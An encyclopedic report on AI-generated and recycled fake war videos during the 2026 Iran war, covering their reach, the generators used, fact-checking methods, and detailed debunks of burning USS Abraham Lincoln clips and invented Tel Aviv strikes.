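# The most-viewed AI-generated fake videos of the 2026 Iran war and how they were debunked

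## The war, the flood of fake videos and the tools for checking them

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, social media users shared many videos of fighting that never happened. Many were AI-generated, meaning that a generative model (a program that produces footage from a written description or a still picture) made the pictures and often the sound. The best-known showed the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in flames, missiles levelling Tel Aviv, the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai on fire, American jets shot down, and Israeli soldiers weeping. Some other clips that viewers took for AI were recordings of military video games or real footage of older events, and nobody has established where a few came from.

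### The course of the war

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the armed forces with its own missiles and navy, fired at Israel and at American bases the same day, and the attacks soon reached several Gulf states. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, authenticated several videos of Iranian strikes on the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain on the first day. *AI on the frontlines*, a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) survey of the first days of the war, reports that a strike also hit a terminal at Dubai airport. People on social media that week therefore had good reason to expect pictures of burning buildings in cities that had seemed safe.

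The fighting widened quickly. *Timeline* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, dates the entry of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon, to 2 March. A day later, an IRGC naval commander declared that Iran had full control of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. On 3 April, Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E over south-western Iran. The Americans recovered its two crew members but lost more aircraft during the search. Because American jets really did come down in this war, viewers could not dismiss a video of a downed jet as fake on its subject alone.

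Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports, and on 21 April President Donald Trump extended the truce indefinitely. A preliminary agreement followed in June, after a new exchange of fire. The US and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June (Xinhua gives the 18th) that opened 60 days of negotiations on a final settlement. According to ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026), the memorandum called for Iran to dilute its stockpile of highly enriched uranium and waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely.

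The agreement did not hold. On 8 July American forces struck 80 Iranian targets, the IRGC attacked 85 American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. The 60 days ended on 17 August without a settlement, and the United States turned to new sanctions. In the autumn the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, extended the fighting to Saudi Arabia. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, described renewed diplomacy on 9 November, but by early December the talks had stalled again. The two sides were still striking each other, though far less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), while the United States blockaded Iran's ports and Iran claimed control of the strait. An American F-16 went down over the strait on 4 December. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military command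 for the Middle East and so a party to the war, blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

### How many fakes, and how many views

The largest figure for the reach of the fakes comes from BBC Verify. About a week into the war, Copeland wrote in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that the AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite pictures the unit had found had together drawn hundreds of millions of views. Copeland did not state how many items were counted, and the figure covers still pictures as well as videos.

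Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, reported on 13 March that The New York Times had identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war from the previous two weeks. A clip with hundreds of copies counts once in this figure, which combines stills and videos. The figure covers only what one newsroom found, so the true total was almost certainly higher. Thompson gave only a rough indication of reach, writing that people had seen the fakes "millions of times" on networks such as X, TikTok and Facebook, and countless more times in private messaging apps.

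At about the same time, Dale's CNN article *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* reported that fakes identified by experts had drawn tens of millions of views. The three newsrooms' figures for the first fortnight of the war therefore range from millions to hundreds of millions. They are technically compatible, since each is a loose minimum for a different, unpublished set of posts, but none of them is a measurement. It is also a little awkward that the highest figure covers the shortest period.

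A view is a platform's own count of how often it displayed or played a post. One person who scrolls past the same clip three times can add three views, and the count includes people who laughed at the clip as well as people who believed it. Each platform also sets its own rule for what counts as a view, so a million views on X and a million on TikTok are not directly comparable.

Each post also has its own view count, so when someone saves a video and uploads it again, the new post starts from zero. BBC Verify found one fake of missiles striking Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts, which users had shared tens of thousands of times. The view count of the biggest of those posts is only a minimum for the clip. Adding up the copies gives a larger number, but it covers only the copies that the fact-checker found, as they stood on the day of the search. It misses deleted posts, whose counts disappear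 with them, and forwarding in private apps, which leaves no public count. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, counted by account when it looked at fake videos of American service members. It found that the fake military videos from at least 11 accounts that mainly posted such clips had 29.6 million views in total. The basis for that total is clear, but it leaves out copies that other people posted elsewhere.

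There is therefore no definitive ranking of the most-viewed fakes, and outsiders could not compile one. They would need a complete list of the clips, every copy of each, and a rule for counting re-edits. One video that Dale describes passes for security-camera footage of Iranian bases blowing up, but three of its clips appear to be AI-generated, and another is real but dates from 2025. In practice, the fakes people call the most-viewed are those for which a newsroom happened to publish a large view count.

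### What had changed since June 2025

AI fakes on the same subjects had appeared during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, in which the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. *The first AI war*, from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), lists invented scenes of a ruined central Tel Aviv, downed F-35 jets, craters in Israeli cities and protests that never took place. One of the first fakes to go viral came from the X account of the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state. According to PolitiFact, Iranian state media also shared an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35.

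After Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, Israel's foreign minister also posted a video that was probably fake, showing the prison gates blowing apart. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that forensic analysis suggested the clip was AI-generated, in part because it contained still pictures of the gates that also appear in a published article.

The false footage of the 2026 war mixed AI-generated clips with footage taken out of context and recordings of video games and flight simulators. *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025) reported the same mix the year before.

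The most visible change was in volume. The most viral fakes of June 2025 drew more than 100 million views, according to BBC Verify figures cited in Sea and Job's *Israel Iran conflict triggers surge in AI driven disinformation*. The figure of hundreds of millions after one week of the new war suggests growth, though neither total comes with a list of the fakes counted. On 4 March 2026, the war's fifth day, BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh said that the conflict might already have broken the record for viral AI-generated videos and images. This was the tentative impression of a specialist who was sorting such clips daily.

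Community Notes, the feature through which X users write corrections to each other's posts and vote on which ones to show, provides better evidence of a trend. Brookings, an American think tank, searched the public data for notes that mention AI and found more than 5,000 since the start of the war, the highest level on record. Such notes made up 1.5 per cent of the total around the American election of 2024, and around 7 or 8 per cent in the two months before the analysis. Some of these notes may be wrong to suspect AI, and the search terms included loose words such as "bot". Part of the rise also came before the war, after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence around immigration enforcement in Minnesota, so arguments about AI fakes seem to have been growing more common on X already.

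Better and more accessible tools contributed to the growth. BBC Verify named four popular ones: Google's video generator Veo, OpenAI's Sora, the Chinese app Seedance, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, which can also make pictures and video. The tools had improved most in sound. Google added it to Veo only in May 2025, a few weeks before the June war. OpenAI followed at the end of September with Sora 2, which produces speech and sound effects to match the picture, and the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, also with sound, in February 2026. By the time the bombing started, a user could type a sentence and get a video of a burning skyline with explosions and screams. In 2022, a faker would have had to find a soundtrack and fit it by hand. Each run of these tools produces only seconds of video, so longer fakes tend to consist of several short shots.

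AI video was cheap to make. When OpenAI opened Sora 2 to developers in October 2025, it charged ten cents per second for the standard version, or eighty cents for an eight-second clip. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that work that once required professional video production now took minutes. A clip could also earn money, since X pays eligible accounts for the engagement their posts receive. When Dale asked what had changed in a year, Sardarizadeh said that far more people could now make a believable video of a major incident in a war. BBC Verify listed the four generators as tools on the market but did not match them to particular clips.

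The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* distinguishes deepfakes, which aim to deceive, from the obviously artificial parodies Iran used to mock Trump during the war. The parodies don't need debunking, though they may well promote a view of the war just as strongly.

### How the checks work

Fact-checkers rely on six main methods and usually combine several of them. Many X users instead asked Grok whether a video was real and often got a wrong answer.

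Source tracing means following reposts back to the earliest upload. The checker searches each platform for the caption's wording, sorts the results by date, and looks in the picture for a username or logo that later posters cropped or blurred. The first upload may predate the supposed event, be labelled as AI-generated, or name a creator whom a reporter can contact. Sometimes the account's other posts expose the fake, because they are all AI-generated disasters. Checkers can also trace news agency pictures. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that photographs that were very probably AI-generated reached *Der Spiegel* and other German newsrooms. They came from an agency called SalamPix and entered German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted to feeding images from an IRGC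 platform into that supply chain without labelling them.

A reverse image search uses a picture instead of words as the query. Common search engines for this, such as Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, reduce the picture to a numerical description of its shapes and colours and return the indexed pictures with the closest descriptions. They work on stills, so the checker first takes a few frames from the video, preferably ones with a distinctive building or face. A match from another year or country exposes recycled footage. The method suits fakes such as a clip from the war's first days that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the American embassy in Riyadh but actually showed an earlier car accident in the city. With an AI-generated clip, a match more often leads to an older copy, which the checker can use to continue tracing the source, or to an existing fact-check.

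Checkers can compare the buildings, roads and signs in a video with satellite images, street-level photographs or other footage of the place it supposedly shows. Journalists from several European broadcasters used this method to confirm real footage of the school in Minab, Iran, where an attack killed at least 168 people. Satellite pictures showed the school beside two IRGC buildings, which the journalists could identify by their Farsi signs. The same method helped expose a fake satellite picture, shared by the Tehran Times, of heavy damage at the American naval base in Bahrain. BBC Verify found a genuine image of the base from February 2025 with three vehicles parked in exactly the same spots. The method requires authentic pictures, and the war made them harder to get. The satellite company Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its high-resolution pictures of the region from four days to two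 weeks, according to The Decoder, and its competitor Vantor withheld images of American and allied bases.

Artefacts are errors that a generator leaves in a video. The model produces frames that resemble the footage it learned from, but nothing guarantees that an object keeps its shape as it moves or that a sign carries real words. Checkers go through the video frame by frame, looking for merging bodies, gibberish lettering, or a badge that disappears from a uniform between frames. Sound can also reveal a fake. A video on Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account appeared to show him addressing Iranians in Farsi. The picture was real, but the Spanish fact-checkers of VerificaRTVE found that the voice was AI-generated and that his lips did not always match it. The useful errors keep changing. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley,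 told Dale that extra fingers, once the standard giveaway, had largely disappeared. Style is a looser clue. Real combat footage is usually filmed from far away and at night, whereas many of the fakes looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles.

AI detectors automate this inspection. Developers train a classifier on large collections of real and generated material to detect statistical differences between the two, many too faint for a person to see. When a user uploads a clip, the program examines its frames, and sometimes its soundtrack, then scores how likely the clip is to be AI-generated. Hive Moderation is a commercial detector. DeepFake-O-Meter, from the University at Buffalo, runs a file through several detection models by different research groups and shows their scores side by side, which can differ. Each score is an estimate based on how closely the clip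 resembles the model's training material.

SynthID works differently because it relies on a watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images and videos they produce. The tools make tiny changes to the pixels, in a pattern that people cannot see but Google's checker can detect. The pattern runs through the whole picture, which helps it survive cropping and compression. A positive result shows that a Google tool generated or edited the file, but not which. A negative result means only that the checker found no watermark, and clips from generators that do not use SynthID don't have one. BBC Verify got a positive result for the Bahrain satellite picture. VerificaRTVE got one for an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which came from a Google model. The Iranian embassy in Austria had published the image after the attack on the school in Minab, in which children really were killed.

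## The USS Abraham Lincoln hit by missiles and burning

The USS Abraham Lincoln had been in the region since late January 2026, and its aircraft took part in the strikes on Iran. By 1 March the IRGC had claimed to have hit the ship with ballistic missiles, and social media users were posting videos of a burning carrier as proof. One of the videos was AI-generated, and another showed a real fire on a different ship in 2020. Fact-checkers could not establish whether two more came from a video game or an AI generator.

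### The Iranian claim and the American denials

On 1 March, CENTCOM replied on X that the IRGC's claim was a lie, that the missiles "didn't even come close" and that the Lincoln was still launching aircraft. Both sides therefore agreed that Iran had fired at the ship. The next day CENTCOM complained that Iran was still claiming to have sunk an American carrier. It said the only carrier hit so far was Iran's own drone carrier, the Shahid Bagheri, which American forces had struck within hours of the start of the war. *Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'* (Malashenko, 2026), published by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, reproduces both statements.

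CENTCOM had an obvious interest in denying damage, and it first offered its own evidence, a photograph of the carrier from 28 February and a video from 1 March. Neither showed the destruction in the viral clips. The photograph proves little, because it may be from before Iran fired.

Outside support was circumstantial at first. In *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026), Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, explained that layers of protection from escort ships and close-range weapons would make sinking a carrier "extremely difficult". People on board and on nearby ships would also have seen a strike, and no such witness had come forward. Malashenko noted that the Lincoln has a crew of at least 3,000, yet only six American service members had died in the whole conflict by the end of its third day. That count also comes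 from the American side, but the Navy could hardly have hidden the loss of a carrier from thousands of families for long.

Much better evidence came later. In August, Fortune (2026) reported concern about supplies and mental health on the Lincoln, which was still supporting operations against Iran after nearly nine months at sea. The carrier docked in San Diego on 8 October, where photographers from the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters recorded its arrival. CBS News' *USS Lincoln docks in San Diego, returning home for first time* (2026) reported more than 4,500 sailors and Marines aboard, with hundreds of relatives and friends waiting for them.

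According to ABC News' *Home at last* (2026), the Lincoln was away for 321 days and went 265 of them without a port visit, the longest such stretch in the Navy's history. Wherever those 265 days fall within the 321, they include all of March, so the ship cannot have gone into a dockyard for repairs after the alleged hit. This rules out a sinking and makes a fire on the scale shown in the videos very hard to believe. The crew could have repaired minor damage at sea, but there is no verified evidence of any.

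Iran's claims about the ship changed over time. *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, reported that a spokesman for the Iranian armed forces' General Staff said on 14 March that the carrier had been "neutralized". The IRGC's navy said that ballistic missiles had put it out of action and made it retreat from the Gulf. By late March the IRGC claimed that cruise missiles had forced the carrier group to change position, which could be true even if every missile had missed. Iran also released a video of this supposed attack, which nobody had independently verified, according to Sharon's fact-check for the Indian site NewsMeter, *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?* (2026).

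Some real fighting at sea lay behind the rumours. Two American officials told CBS News in March that a Navy ship had fired its deck gun at an Iranian vessel and missed, and that a helicopter then hit the vessel with two Hellfire missiles. CENTCOM declined to comment, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*, a digest of other outlets' reporting. To rebut the claims about the carrier, CENTCOM kept publishing images of it at work, including a video of flight operations on 2 April.

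### The clip that "sank" the carrier

The Lincoln video with the highest published view count appeared in an X post on 1 March that claimed Iranian missiles had sunk the ship in the Persian Gulf. Tuquero recorded 8 million views by midday on 2 March. The blurry clip shows smoke and flames rising from a carrier with aircraft on its deck.

Malashenko found an earlier copy on TikTok. A tool from the investigative group Bellingcat that extracts TikTok upload times showed that it was posted on 28 February, the first day of the war. This copy was uncropped, with red bands above and below the picture and an Arabic caption saying that Iran had bombed an American carrier in the Red Sea. The X post named a different sea, and news reports at the time placed the Lincoln in a third, the Arabian Sea.

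The last seconds of the TikTok video show another account's watermark, but that account had no public posts when Malashenko looked. The copies that PolitiFact examined carried an Instagram username, and that account no longer existed. Neither name led to the video's creator, an AI label or a better copy. Malashenko also found no footage of the event from another angle, which would be odd if a ship carrying thousands of people had sunk among its escorts.

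From a distance, the aircraft in the clip look like a group of parked planes, but as the video goes on they turn into an unrecognisable mass with fused wings. Tuquero also noticed planes with unrealistic shapes.

Malashenko nevertheless thought the clip was probably game footage, but could not entirely rule out AI. The likely source was Arma 3, a military simulation game that players can modify with new vehicles, weapons and terrain to resemble almost any conflict. Its developer, Bohemia Interactive, has warned that people who pass off game recordings as news often lower the picture quality to hide signs that the footage comes from a game. The blur in the carrier clip fits that pattern.

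Blur is weak evidence that the clip came from a game, since it hides an AI generator's errors equally well. The fused wings arguably suggest AI, because AI generators often make this mistake, whereas a game engine draws each aircraft as a fixed three-dimensional model, so two of them should not merge. Heavy compression might also produce a similar smear. The clip is certainly not footage of the Lincoln, but the fact-checkers could not show whether it was AI-generated or recorded from a game.

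### Comparing the deck with photographs

Comparing the deck of the ship in the "sunk" clip with photographs of the Lincoln shows that they are not the same ship, and anyone can repeat this check without special software. Painted lines mark the runway on a carrier's flight deck, and the deck extends beyond them. The runway's position relative to the deck's edges is therefore a fairly stable feature of the ship.

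Tuquero started with a still from the X video in which the runway lines were visible. For comparison, PolitiFact used two authentic AP photographs of the Lincoln, one from 17 May 2019 and the other from 22 January 2026, about five weeks before the war. Using photographs taken years apart helps to establish that the layout is permanent.

PolitiFact then drew red lines along the painted runway markings and green lines over the empty space beside them, and compared the results. The AP photographs show empty deck on both sides of the runway, but the video shows it on only one. Blur and camera angle matter less here than they would in measuring the ship, because the comparison depends only on whether a strip of deck exists.

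The ship in the video lacks the outer strip of the real Lincoln's deck, and missile damage does not explain the difference. An explosion would leave a ragged edge, but the ship's edges in the clip are clean, which shows that the strip was never there.

Comparing the decks can show that the ship is the wrong one, but not which tool made the clip, because a game modeller and an AI model can both get a carrier's deck wrong. PolitiFact's original check therefore called the clip fake without saying how it was made. Ten days later, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) used the same comparison in a passage on spotting AI-generated images. The article offered no further evidence that this clip was AI-generated, so it should not count as a second, firmer verdict.

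The Independent, a British newspaper, also checked runway markings, comparing a carrier clip with nearly four million views against satellite images. This could well be another copy of the "sunk" clip, since it has the same kind of flaw and the lower view count may belong to a different post. But neither PolitiFact nor Lead Stories linked its clip to the newspaper's, and almost any generic carrier would fail a comparison with the Lincoln's deck, so the similar flaw doesn't prove that the clips are the same.

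### Two clips from the summer of 2025

Another video, 13 seconds long, was posted on X on 1 March with text boasting that four ballistic missiles had been enough for the Lincoln. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, found the same footage in another user's post from 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war. Its Arabic caption described the footage as the first Iranian response against the American carrier in the Red Sea and asked readers to help share it.

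Soch Fact Check (2026), a Pakistani outlet, tested the date independently. By then, the Facebook post that Duke had found survived only in a web archive. Soch Fact Check searched for the wording of its caption and found another copy from 24 June 2025 and several more from 23 June. It then matched a frame from the 2025 video to one from the 2026 clip. The footage therefore predates the 2026 war and cannot show an attack during it, whatever the video's origin.

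The clip's origin remains uncertain. Duke's headline called it an "Old Game Video", with more certainty than the evidence supports. The article opened by saying that the clip appeared to come from Arma 3, but later said that Lead Stories could not conclusively determine the source and that the game was one possibility. Soch Fact Check could not confirm that the game was the source either. It reported that the French news agency AFP had also checked the clip and found it old and visually unrealistic.

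This clip seems to have reached far fewer people than the "sunk" video. Soch Fact Check found at least seven Facebook posts of it, three of which had more than 12,800 views combined. Those figures exclude X and Instagram, where the clip also circulated.

The clearest AI case is a video of fire and smoke on a ship, which an Instagram user called Nakroos posted on 27 August 2025. Copies with a caption about Iranian ballistic missiles spread in March 2026, and Sharon then found the original with a reverse image search. Nakroos's account advertises AI commercials and short films. In the original caption, Nakroos wrote that the shot was "10000% ai generated", that it was an experiment in making disasters that look real, and that more crashes and explosions would follow. Nakroos described the scene as an accident in the middle of nowhere and did not mention Iran.

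Hive Moderation gave the video a score of 99.9 per cent, which agrees with the maker's own admission but adds little to it. According to Particle.news, AFP also matched a widely shared clip of the burning carrier to an Instagram post from August 2025, and found that the clip's creator had used Veo 2, an older, silent version of Google's generator. This is very probably the Nakroos video, since the month, platform and subject all match. Sharon did not name a generator, report a test for SynthID or give a view count.

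The maker's disclosure was in the original Instagram caption, but the caption was left out when the video was reposted elsewhere. Viewers in March saw the burning carrier with a new explanation instead.

### Real footage of another burning ship

Some of the most persuasive videos showed a real American warship on fire, the USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship that caught fire on 12 July 2020 while moored in San Diego. The Navy later scrapped it because repairs would have cost too much. Like an aircraft carrier, the ship had a flat deck with a tower on one side, so a casual viewer could easily mistake it for one.

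A Threads user posted footage of that fire on 1 March 2026 with an Urdu caption about a ballistic missile attack on the Lincoln. When Thai PBS checked the claim in *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier* (2026), the post had more than 1,200 likes and 400 shares, and most of the comments supported it. The Thai broadcaster's checkers ran the video through Google Lens and found reports of the 2020 fire. They confirmed the match by the number on the ship's tower, which was 6 on the Bonhomme Richard and is 72 on the Lincoln. The fact-check concluded that Iran had used the old footage, but it identified no poster other than the Threads user and gave no evidence of a connection to the Iranian state.

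Social media users had already misused the footage in November 2024, when they passed it off, together with recordings from Arma 3, as a Houthi attack on the same carrier. *Arma 3 clips and old footage shared as attacks from Yemen*, by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, identified a longer and clearer version published by the US Navy, in which a helicopter fights the fire. Another Full Fact check, *Old video of burning US ship shared with incorrect claims*, traced parts of a compilation to the US military's public video archive.

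The footage still resurfaced with almost every new Iranian claim. After the IRGC's navy said it had put the carrier out of action, a 26-second version circulated as a "leaked clip", which Fact Crescendo's *Old video of US navy ship fire falsely shared as Iranian attack* traced to the original. Alphonso (2026), in *2020 US Navy Ship Fire Shared As Iranian Attack On USS Lincoln*, debunked the footage again on 13 March for the Indian site BOOM. On 5 April, after the IRGC had begun to speak of cruise missiles, Misbar's *Video Does Not Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Targeted by Iranian Missiles* (2026) examined a video of a supposed cruise missile strike in the northern Indian Ocean, which also dated from July 2020. An AI detector would be of little use against such footage, because it would be correct to classify the pictures as real.

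Users also shared still pictures in support of the same claim. On 3 March an X user posted a photograph of a wrecked flight deck and asked in Spanish what had happened to the "Abraham". Payne (2026), in *Photo Does NOT Show Damage To The Deck*, used a reverse image search to find the original in the Getty Images collection. It shows crews repairing the USS Forrestal in 1967, after a fire that killed 134 sailors off Vietnam. Another picture, shared hundreds of times, showed the Lincoln in flames and was made with Google's AI tools. Full Fact found a small diamond in the corner, which marks images from Google's chatbot Gemini, and detected a SynthID watermark through a reverse image search.

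### Which clips are the same

PolitiFact and Lead Stories almost certainly examined the same "sunk" video, because the X captions they quote match nearly word for word and both outlets describe malformed aircraft. They also treated the 13-second clip from June 2025 as a separate video. The Bonhomme Richard footage shows an identifiable real ship, so it cannot be any of the other videos.

The Nakroos video's relation to the others is less clear. If Nakroos made it for the post of 27 August 2025, it cannot be the clip that was already on Facebook two months earlier. It could, however, be the source of the "sunk" video. The earliest copy Malashenko found of the "sunk" video dates from February 2026, six months after the Nakroos post, and someone had degraded the picture enough to defeat many reverse image searches. Neither Lead Stories nor NewsMeter compared the two videos, so this is only a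 possibility. A frame-by-frame comparison would quickly test it, and a match would show that the "sunk" video was made with AI rather than taken from a game.

### President Trump's call to a general

On 15 March, President Trump complained on Truth Social that Iran and the news media were showing the Lincoln "burning uncontrollably in the Ocean", in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, and he blamed AI. It was one of three examples of Iranian deception he gave that day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026).

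The next day Trump said he had called a general to ask why the Abraham Lincoln looked as though it was burning down. In the versions that Yeni Şafak and Tyla published, the general replied that it was not burning and that "not a bullet was ever fired at it". Trump described the episode as his "first glimpse of AI". PolitiFact reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth separately spoke of fake footage of the burning carrier.

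The general's reply, as Trump told it, conflicts with CENTCOM's 1 March statement that Iran launched missiles at the Lincoln and that they missed by a wide margin. Either the general or Trump was speaking loosely. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the ship was not on fire.

It is unclear which footage Trump had seen. The "sunk" clip is an obvious candidate because it had 8 million views, but the Bonhomme Richard footage was circulating again on 13 March, two days before his post. If Trump saw the Nakroos video, he checked on a US ship because of an AI video that its maker had openly labelled. If he saw the Bonhomme Richard footage, he was wrong to attribute it to AI, because it showed a real fire in San Diego in 2020, during his first term. His statement that the war footage he had seen was "all AI" cannot be right for the Lincoln videos as a group.

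### Carrier fakes after the first weeks

Videos of burning carriers remained popular, whether or not they named the Lincoln. On 2 March a YouTube user posted a short video of a massive fire on an unnamed American carrier, with hashtags that included "viral" and "trend". Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show A Real Fire On Board U.S. Destroyer*, checked the video with Gemini, which found no SynthID watermark, and with Hive Moderation, which gave it a 100 per cent score for AI-generated content. Payne also quoted Gemini's list of visual flaws, including fighter jets that seem to melt into the deck and smoke that is too uniform. This list is a chatbot's opinion and deserves much less weight than the watermark check, which gave a definite result, although viewers can check the jets themselves.

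A real fire in the laundry of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford on 12 March led to another fake. Ten days later the account of George Galloway, a former British member of parliament, posted a video of a badly damaged ship with a sarcastic remark about the "Laundry Room fire". This video did carry the Google watermark, as Payne reported in *Video Does NOT Show Damage On USS Gerald R. Ford* (2026), and Hive Moderation again gave 100 per cent. The words "FOOTAGE RENDERED" also appeared across the picture. On 12 April a Facebook user posted a different AI-generated video of a burning carrier that resembled the Ford and said it was in the Strait of Hormuz. SeeCheck's *Video Allegedly Showing Fire on a U.S. Aircraft Carrier* credits the Spanish fact-checkers of Newtral with spotting the signs of AI.

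Some of these fakes were crude. In July, a Threads account illustrated a post about Iranian warnings over the strait with a video of missiles hitting an American "carrier" that looked more like a Second World War battleship. Its flag hung stiffly beside an explosion. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack*, reported a Hive score of 99.8 per cent, but anyone who knew what a modern carrier looks like could have recognized the fake without it. The post's text did not mention an attack on a ship, so viewers got that idea from the video.

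Users also reposted old AI clips as footage of new attacks. On 7 September an X user claimed that Iranian missiles had hit two American carriers in the Sea of Oman and seriously injured dozens of soldiers. In *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*, Payne (2026) used an Instagram watermark to trace the attached video to a Portuguese-language account that had posted it on 17 March. In the original caption, the account described "shocking images" of a burning warship, but added that there was no official confirmation and warned of AI-generated videos in wartime. It did not tell viewers that this video was one of them. Hive Moderation gave the original a score of 100 per cent for AI-generated content. Payne also pointed to a synthetic narrator, people moving oddly on the deck and the lack of a wake from the moving ship.

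The September post was more believable because Iran did try to attack an American warship that month. CENTCOM said the ship evaded the attacks and no Americans were hurt. Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) mentioned this incident on 3 November, when an X user claimed that another massive missile and drone attack on a carrier had happened "about an hour ago".

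The 14-second clip in the November post had first circulated with the opposite story. On 28 May, an X account used it to announce an American attack on the Shahid Bagheri, the Iranian drone carrier that American forces had in fact struck at the start of the war. The May post carried a "Made with AI" label, but Hive Moderation gave the video only a 56.9 per cent chance of being AI-generated. *FAKE Video Shows U.S. Strike on Iranian Drone Carrier IRIS Shahid Bagheri* (Payne, 2026) cited stronger evidence from the clip itself. An F/A-18 fighter with American markings stood on the supposedly Iranian deck, and everyone on board spoke English. These details fitted the November story, in which the ship was supposed to be American, so Lead Stories relied instead on the clip's age, the absence of any report of an attack, and a 99 per cent score from a different detector, AI or Not.

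## Missiles over Tel Aviv and other invented scenes of ruined Israeli cities

People who faked scenes of destruction in Israel usually set them in Tel Aviv. The best-known example is a ten-second clip of missiles hitting apartment blocks below the city's skyline. It went online on 2 March 2026 with a notice that it was AI-generated, and a day later X users were passing it off as news. Other AI clips showed a harbour under attack, a barrage at night and a collapsing building. However, a video said to show travellers rioting at Ben Gurion Airport was real footage of a brawl in a Jerusalem cinema.

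### What Iran's missiles really did

Iran did hit Tel Aviv. *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated* (Alphonso, 2026) cites a Times of Israel report that a missile struck a residential block there on 1 March, killing a woman and injuring dozens of people. *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026* (Malashenko, 2026) notes that the Israeli military reported strikes on central Israel, including Tel Aviv, on 3 March, the day the fake clip went viral on X.

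By about 11 March, 14 people had died in Israel, including 12 civilians, and more than 2,600 had been injured. EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires* takes these figures from the Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank affiliated with Tel Aviv University. The missiles had hit several buildings but caused nothing like the devastation in the viral videos, according to ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026), a digest of work by the Persian-language fact-checkers of Factnameh.

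Israel's military censor made it harder to settle arguments about the damage. The rules forbid pictures that reveal where interceptor missiles are or which military sites the enemy has hit, and EBU Spotlight suggests that this may have encouraged rumours of a cover-up. On 10 March, for instance, an X user claimed that Tel Aviv was in flames and without power, and that Israel was threatening five years in prison for anyone who filmed it. The attached video was older than the war. A lack of news reports proves little about a claimed hit on an air base, which censorship could plausibly hide for a while, but it could hardly hide whole streets of flattened apartment blocks in a city full of foreign reporters and residents with phones.

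Some people rejected direct evidence too. George Galloway, whose account later posted one of the carrier fakes, narrated a video with AI imagery, saying that Tel Aviv "now looks like Gaza". He cited friends near Dizengoff Square. Eylon Levy, a former Israeli government spokesman, replied by filming himself in the square with an iced coffee and an undamaged plaza behind him. Levy is partisan, but anyone could have checked the location. *Is Netanyahu dead?*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency article, reports that one commenter still called his video propaganda and insisted that the city was "basically flattened out".

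### A video that came with an AI notice

The ten-second clip shows a view over rooftops and parked cars towards a row of high-rise buildings. Several missiles leave white trails across a clear blue sky, then explosions go off among the apartment blocks and smoke rises from the impact sites.

Malashenko traced the video to a Facebook account and a linked Instagram account, which both published it on 2 March with identical captions. The captions read like instructions for a text-to-video tool, describing a camera far from Tel Aviv and already zoomed in on the skyline, sirens wailing faintly, a bright streak dropping towards the city, and a slight shake as the person filming adjusts the zoom. They ended by saying that the video "is created with AI and is intended for entertainment purposes only".

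*AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War* (Šehović, 2026), from the Bosnian fact-checking site Raskrinkavanje, names the Facebook page as Vids Booster. *Documenting the war or fabricating it?* (2026), from the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, traces the clip to an Instagram account called ParallelVerse, where the caption carried the same notice. These are probably the two linked accounts, although neither outlet gives both names. Alt News dates the Instagram post to 3 March, a day later than Lead Stories does, but the time difference between India and the United States could easily explain that.

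A third newsroom, the Australian news agency AAP, found the same origin. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, ran a reverse image search that led to an Instagram post with a prompt and the same notice.

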